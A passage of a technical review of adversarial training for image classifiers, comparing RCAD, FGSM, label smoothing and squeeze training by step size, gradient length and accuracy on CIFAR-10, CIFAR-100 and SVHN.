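The published results don't show how much of RCAD's advantage over FGSM training comes from its uncertain target, because they don't include a run with a confident target and a large step. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, FGSM training reached 27.1% accuracy and RCAD reached 30.4%. If the missing run scored 30%, the larger step would explain nearly all of the 3.3-point gap. If it scored 25%, the large step would help only in combination with an uncertain target.

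Indirect evidence is mixed on whether a confident target would work at a large step. Wen and colleagues trained with one-hot labels at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, and clean accuracy fell as the budget grew. If that trend continued, a confident target would do badly at a large step. But they trained on perturbed images, and the trend may not apply to RCAD, which keeps the full loss on clean images and gives the moved ones little weight. The result for smoothing at α = 0.5 is more encouraging, since a target of 0.8 is closer to full confidence than to uniform.

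ME-ADA also trains with confident targets and came within 0.4 points of RCAD on the four full-size datasets. Setlur and colleagues give a step size of about 0.05 for such methods, but ME-ADA takes several steps and has no fixed limit on the total change. It may have moved images much further than 0.05, so it doesn't clearly belong in either column.

The missing run, which would take little compute, would keep RCAD's clean loss and moved images but replace the entropy reward with the cross-entropy for the original label. The weight λ would need tuning again. At an output of (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) with class 1 true, the one-hot gradient on the true class is −0.995, about 38 times the size of the entropy gradient, so RCAD's weight of 0.02 would have a much stronger effect there. A second run that moved the images the same distance in random directions would show whether they have to move along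 the loss gradient.

### Why a small step can backfire

Setlur and colleagues also tried RCAD with a step size of α = 0.01 on the linear toy problem, where α = 0.7 had recovered the best classifier. The smaller step did worse than standard training and put more weight on the noise features. Their explanation is that an input that has barely moved still contains most of the true feature, so rewarding uncertainty on it makes the model unlearn that feature.

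The toy problem's numbers support this, but also show that the small sample matters. Each of the eight noise features has a standard deviation of 1, but in a sample of 20 points, some combination of them usually has a standard deviation of only about 0.43. The table gives the average of exp(−|score|), the stand-in for entropy that RCAD maximises in this problem, for a model that relies on only one of the two.

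| The model relies on | α = 0.01 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The true feature | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| The quiet noise combination | 0.73 | 0.53 |

With the small step, the objective favours the noise combination because many of its scores are already near zero, while the true feature keeps every input about half a unit from the boundary. The large step subtracts 0.7 from every margin. Margins under the true feature go from about 0.5 to about −0.2, which is closer to the boundary, while those under the noise combination go from around 0 to around −0.7, which is further away. The objective then favours the true feature.

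With unlimited data, no combination of the noise features would vary this little. Each combination would have a standard deviation of 1 and a value of only 0.52 at the small step, and even α = 0.01 would favour the true feature. The failure is therefore partly due to having only 20 data points. It may still be relevant to the step-size experiment on CIFAR-100, which used only 20 images per class, but a deep network can respond in many more ways than a linear model with nine weights.

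### Step sizes on different scales

Setlur and colleagues describe RCAD's step as ten times larger than the step in adversarial training, and in one place as orders of magnitude larger. The tenfold figure matches the values of α, about 0.5 for RCAD and 0.05 for the other methods, but α means different things in the two formulas.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every pixel value by α. An image with n values then moves a straight-line (L₂) distance of

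α · √n

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so α = 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same α moves a Tiny-ImageNet image, which has 12,288 values, about 5.5.

RCAD uses the raw gradient, so its distance is

α · (length of the gradient)

With α = 0.5, RCAD moves a CIFAR image further than FGSM does only if the gradient is longer than about 5.5. Moving the image ten times as far as FGSM does would require a gradient length of about 55. That distance is half the greatest possible, which is from an entirely black image to an entirely white one.

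Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured gradient lengths on CIFAR-10 test images for two networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training. They report average squared lengths for pixels running from −1 to 1. The table shows the square roots of these averages, converted to the 0–1 pixel scale.

| Network and images | Gradient length | Distance with α = 0.5 |
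|---|---|---|
| Standard, classified correctly | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Standard, misclassified | 172 | 86 |
| Adversarially trained, classified correctly | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarially trained, misclassified | 10.8 | 5.4 |

The same α would move a typical misclassified image out of the range of valid pictures, but it would move a typical correctly classified image less than twice as far as FGSM does with α = 0.05. The image with the smallest gradient would move practically zero distance. These are not RCAD's networks, and a few very large gradients dominate the averages, so we cannot use the table to determine how far RCAD's own images moved. It does show that the same α can move different images by vastly different distances.

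The distance an image moves also depends on how its pixels are scaled. If pixels run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient is half as long and each unit of movement equals half a unit on the original scale, so the same α moves the image a quarter as far. Correctly classified images in the standard network would then move about 1.2 in the original units, less than half of FGSM's 2.8.

The formula and pseudocode that Setlur and colleagues published do not rescale the gradient. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images before differentiating would also make every step 128 times shorter, unless the program corrected for this. The best evidence that RCAD's steps were large is that the printed examples look very different from the original photographs. "Ten times larger" is therefore a fair description of the setting, but not a measurement of how far the images moved.

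This also affects the four-way comparison. If the smoothing runs at α = 0.02 used the raw gradient, many images hardly moved, and the method was close to ordinary label smoothing. If they used the sign of the gradient, every CIFAR image moved an L₂ distance of about 1.1. A cleaner experiment would fix the L₂ distance and report it for every method.

### Step size and step count with the true label

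With confident targets, the size of each step seems to matter less than the total distance. Wang and Zhang trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels and a budget of 8. The attack on one network took seven steps of size 2, the usual setting, and the attack on the other took two steps of size 8. Both attacks started from a random point within the budget.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
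|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2 | 88.0% | 51.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| 2 steps of 8 | 88.2% | 50.5% | 46.7% | 46.2% |

Making each step four times as large changed clean accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by about one point. The coarser attack needs two gradient computations instead of seven, and its two steps of 8 can move a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues changed the budget, clean accuracy fell.

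Wang and Zhang suggest that adversarial training works mainly by making the loss flatter. For a small change of at most ε per pixel, the worst-case loss is roughly

clean loss + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient)

Under a linear approximation of the loss, training on the perturbed input penalises the slope of the loss, with a larger penalty for larger ε. The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays nearly constant between the original and perturbed inputs. Over a distance as large as RCAD's, it is a poor guide to the loss at the perturbed input.

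Single-step training is more fragile. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that it can fail suddenly. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD quickly collapses to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. Longer steps make the collapse more likely. A one-step attack from the clean image always moves the input the same distance, so the network can learn to classify inputs at that distance correctly without becoming robust to smaller changes. Kurakin and colleagues had avoided a milder version of this problem by choosing the step size at random.

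To prevent such failures, Wang and Zhang combine a random starting point with a step towards the most probable wrong class. They report that these two changes made one-step training about as robust as multi-step training. When they also softened the labels, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 63.7%, compared with 47.2% for the usual method. That gain is far larger than those Jin and colleagues found from softening under similar attacks. It may partly reflect gradient masking, since Wang and Zhang set out to shrink the gradient that the attack follows.

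A confident target at RCAD's step size might lead to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found, because RCAD also takes a single step whose direction depends on the true label. A network trained for full confidence could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Doing so wouldn't help a network trained with an entropy reward, because its best output is uniform whatever the label is. This may be an advantage of uncertain targets at large steps, and the missing run with a confident target at RCAD's step size would test it.

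### Moving the input to lower the loss

All the methods so far move the input so that the loss rises, or at least so that the model becomes less certain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the opposite movement. They reversed the sign in PGD,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL))

and called the results collaborative examples. The image still looks the same to a person, but the model becomes more confident in the true class. On CIFAR-10 test images, 100 steps of size 1 lowered a standard network's average loss from about 0.2 to almost zero. Adversarially trained networks resisted this too, and their loss was harder to bring down to zero.

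One-hot labels provide almost no training signal on collaborative examples, which are inputs perturbed to make the model more confident in the true class. If the model gives that class a probability of 0.999, the gradient on its logit is −0.001. Li and colleagues instead trained on clean images with the true label and penalized the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and collaborative versions. Reducing the extra confidence that the perturbation produces can lower this penalty.

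This made networks partly robust to attacks they had not trained on. With a budget of 8, accuracy under PGD on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was well above the roughly 0% of standard training, but far below that of TRADES. Robust overfitting also seemed more severe than with ordinary adversarial training.

A linear approximation suggests why the method works. Close to an image, if one perturbation lowers the loss, the opposite perturbation raises it by about the same amount, so flattening the loss in one direction also flattens it in the other. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, which may be why the method is weaker than adversarial training. If an image has a loss of 0.2, a perturbation can lower it by at most 0.2, while an attack can raise it by much more.

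The collaborative and adversarial perturbations are exact opposites only at the first step. Li and colleagues found that after many steps the angle between them was close to 90°, as it would be for two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. On a more robust network, the angles were further from 90°. Training on collaborative examples therefore covers different parts of the input's neighbourhood than adversarial training does, which is a reason to combine the two.

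Someone can also use this movement to deceive. In 2022, Lue Tao and colleagues studied "hypocritical examples", their term for images that a model misclassifies until a small perturbation makes it classify them correctly. Suppose a seller leaves a model with 80% accuracy unchanged but perturbs the buyer's test images in this way. If the perturbation corrects every mistake, the buyer measures 100% accuracy and accepts a model that will misclassify a fifth of ordinary images. Tao and colleagues defended against this with a penalty similar to the one that Li and colleagues used on collaborative examples.

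### Squeeze training

Li and colleagues' full method, squeeze training, uses a pair of perturbed inputs for each image and trains the model to give both the same output:

1. The trainer makes two copies of the image with a tiny amount of random noise.
2. Among the clean image and the two copies, the one with the highest loss becomes the adversarial example, and the one with the lowest becomes the collaborative example.
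3. Both take a sign step that increases the difference between their outputs, and the trainer projects them back into the budget. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. The model trains on the clean image with its true label, plus β times the remaining difference within the pair.

The difference between two outputs is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Suppose there are two classes and the true class has a probability of 0.7 on the clean image, 0.4 on the adversarial one and 0.95 on the collaborative one. The difference is then 0.19 between the clean and adversarial outputs and 0.92 between the adversarial and collaborative outputs, which is the difference that squeeze training penalises.

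The attack in TRADES searches for any large difference from the clean output, so it sometimes finds a collaborative example by accident. Li and colleagues found that less than half of its examples were collaborative throughout training, and that the share kept falling. Squeeze training is designed to include one collaborative and one adversarial example for every image. Its penalty also leaves out the clean output, so training never pulls that output directly towards the adversarial one. Li and colleagues expected this to protect clean accuracy.

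The table gives percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. Each figure is the average of seven runs with a ResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one-hot | 82.78 / 47.63 | 57.27 / 24.60 | 89.21 / 45.96 |
| TRADES | 82.41 / 49.37 | 57.94 / 24.71 | 90.20 / 49.51 |
| MART | 80.70 / 47.49 | 55.03 / 25.13 | 88.70 / 44.98 |
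| Squeeze training | 83.10 / 50.50 | 58.44 / 25.61 | 90.68 / 50.54 |

Squeeze training was best on both measures for all three datasets. It improved clean accuracy over one-hot adversarial training by 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 points. These gains are small compared with how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since a ResNet-18 with standard training in the same work reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on CIFAR-100. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, the advantage over TRADES shrank to 0.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy.

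Squeeze training needs more computation because it uses two perturbed inputs per image, but tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 indicate that this is not the main cause of its gains. TRADES reached 81.6% clean and 49.8% robust accuracy with twice as many attack steps, and 82.6% and 49.5% with two perturbed examples per image. Neither matched squeeze training. Halving the number of steps in squeeze training lowered its robust accuracy to 49.5%, still slightly above ordinary TRADES, and raised its clean accuracy to 84.4%.

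They also found moderate gradient masking when they used one measure of difference to search for the pair and another to train. Accuracy rose under twenty-step PGD but fell under stronger attacks. This fits the concern about mismatched losses that follows from Mądry and colleagues' argument. The same problem could also affect methods like RCAD, whose attack raises the cross-entropy while its training term rewards entropy.

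Squeeze training gives the clean image a one-hot target and uses the outputs of the two perturbed images as targets for each other. This usually raises confidence in the true class on the adversarial example and lowers it on the collaborative example, even though the collaborative example's label is still correct and the model already predicts it. Squeeze training therefore does not fully support either side of the dispute about confidence. Lower confidence can be useful even when an input's label is not in doubt, as it was in Decreasing Adversarial Certainty. Squeeze training lowers it because the model's confidence should not depend on a change too small to see.
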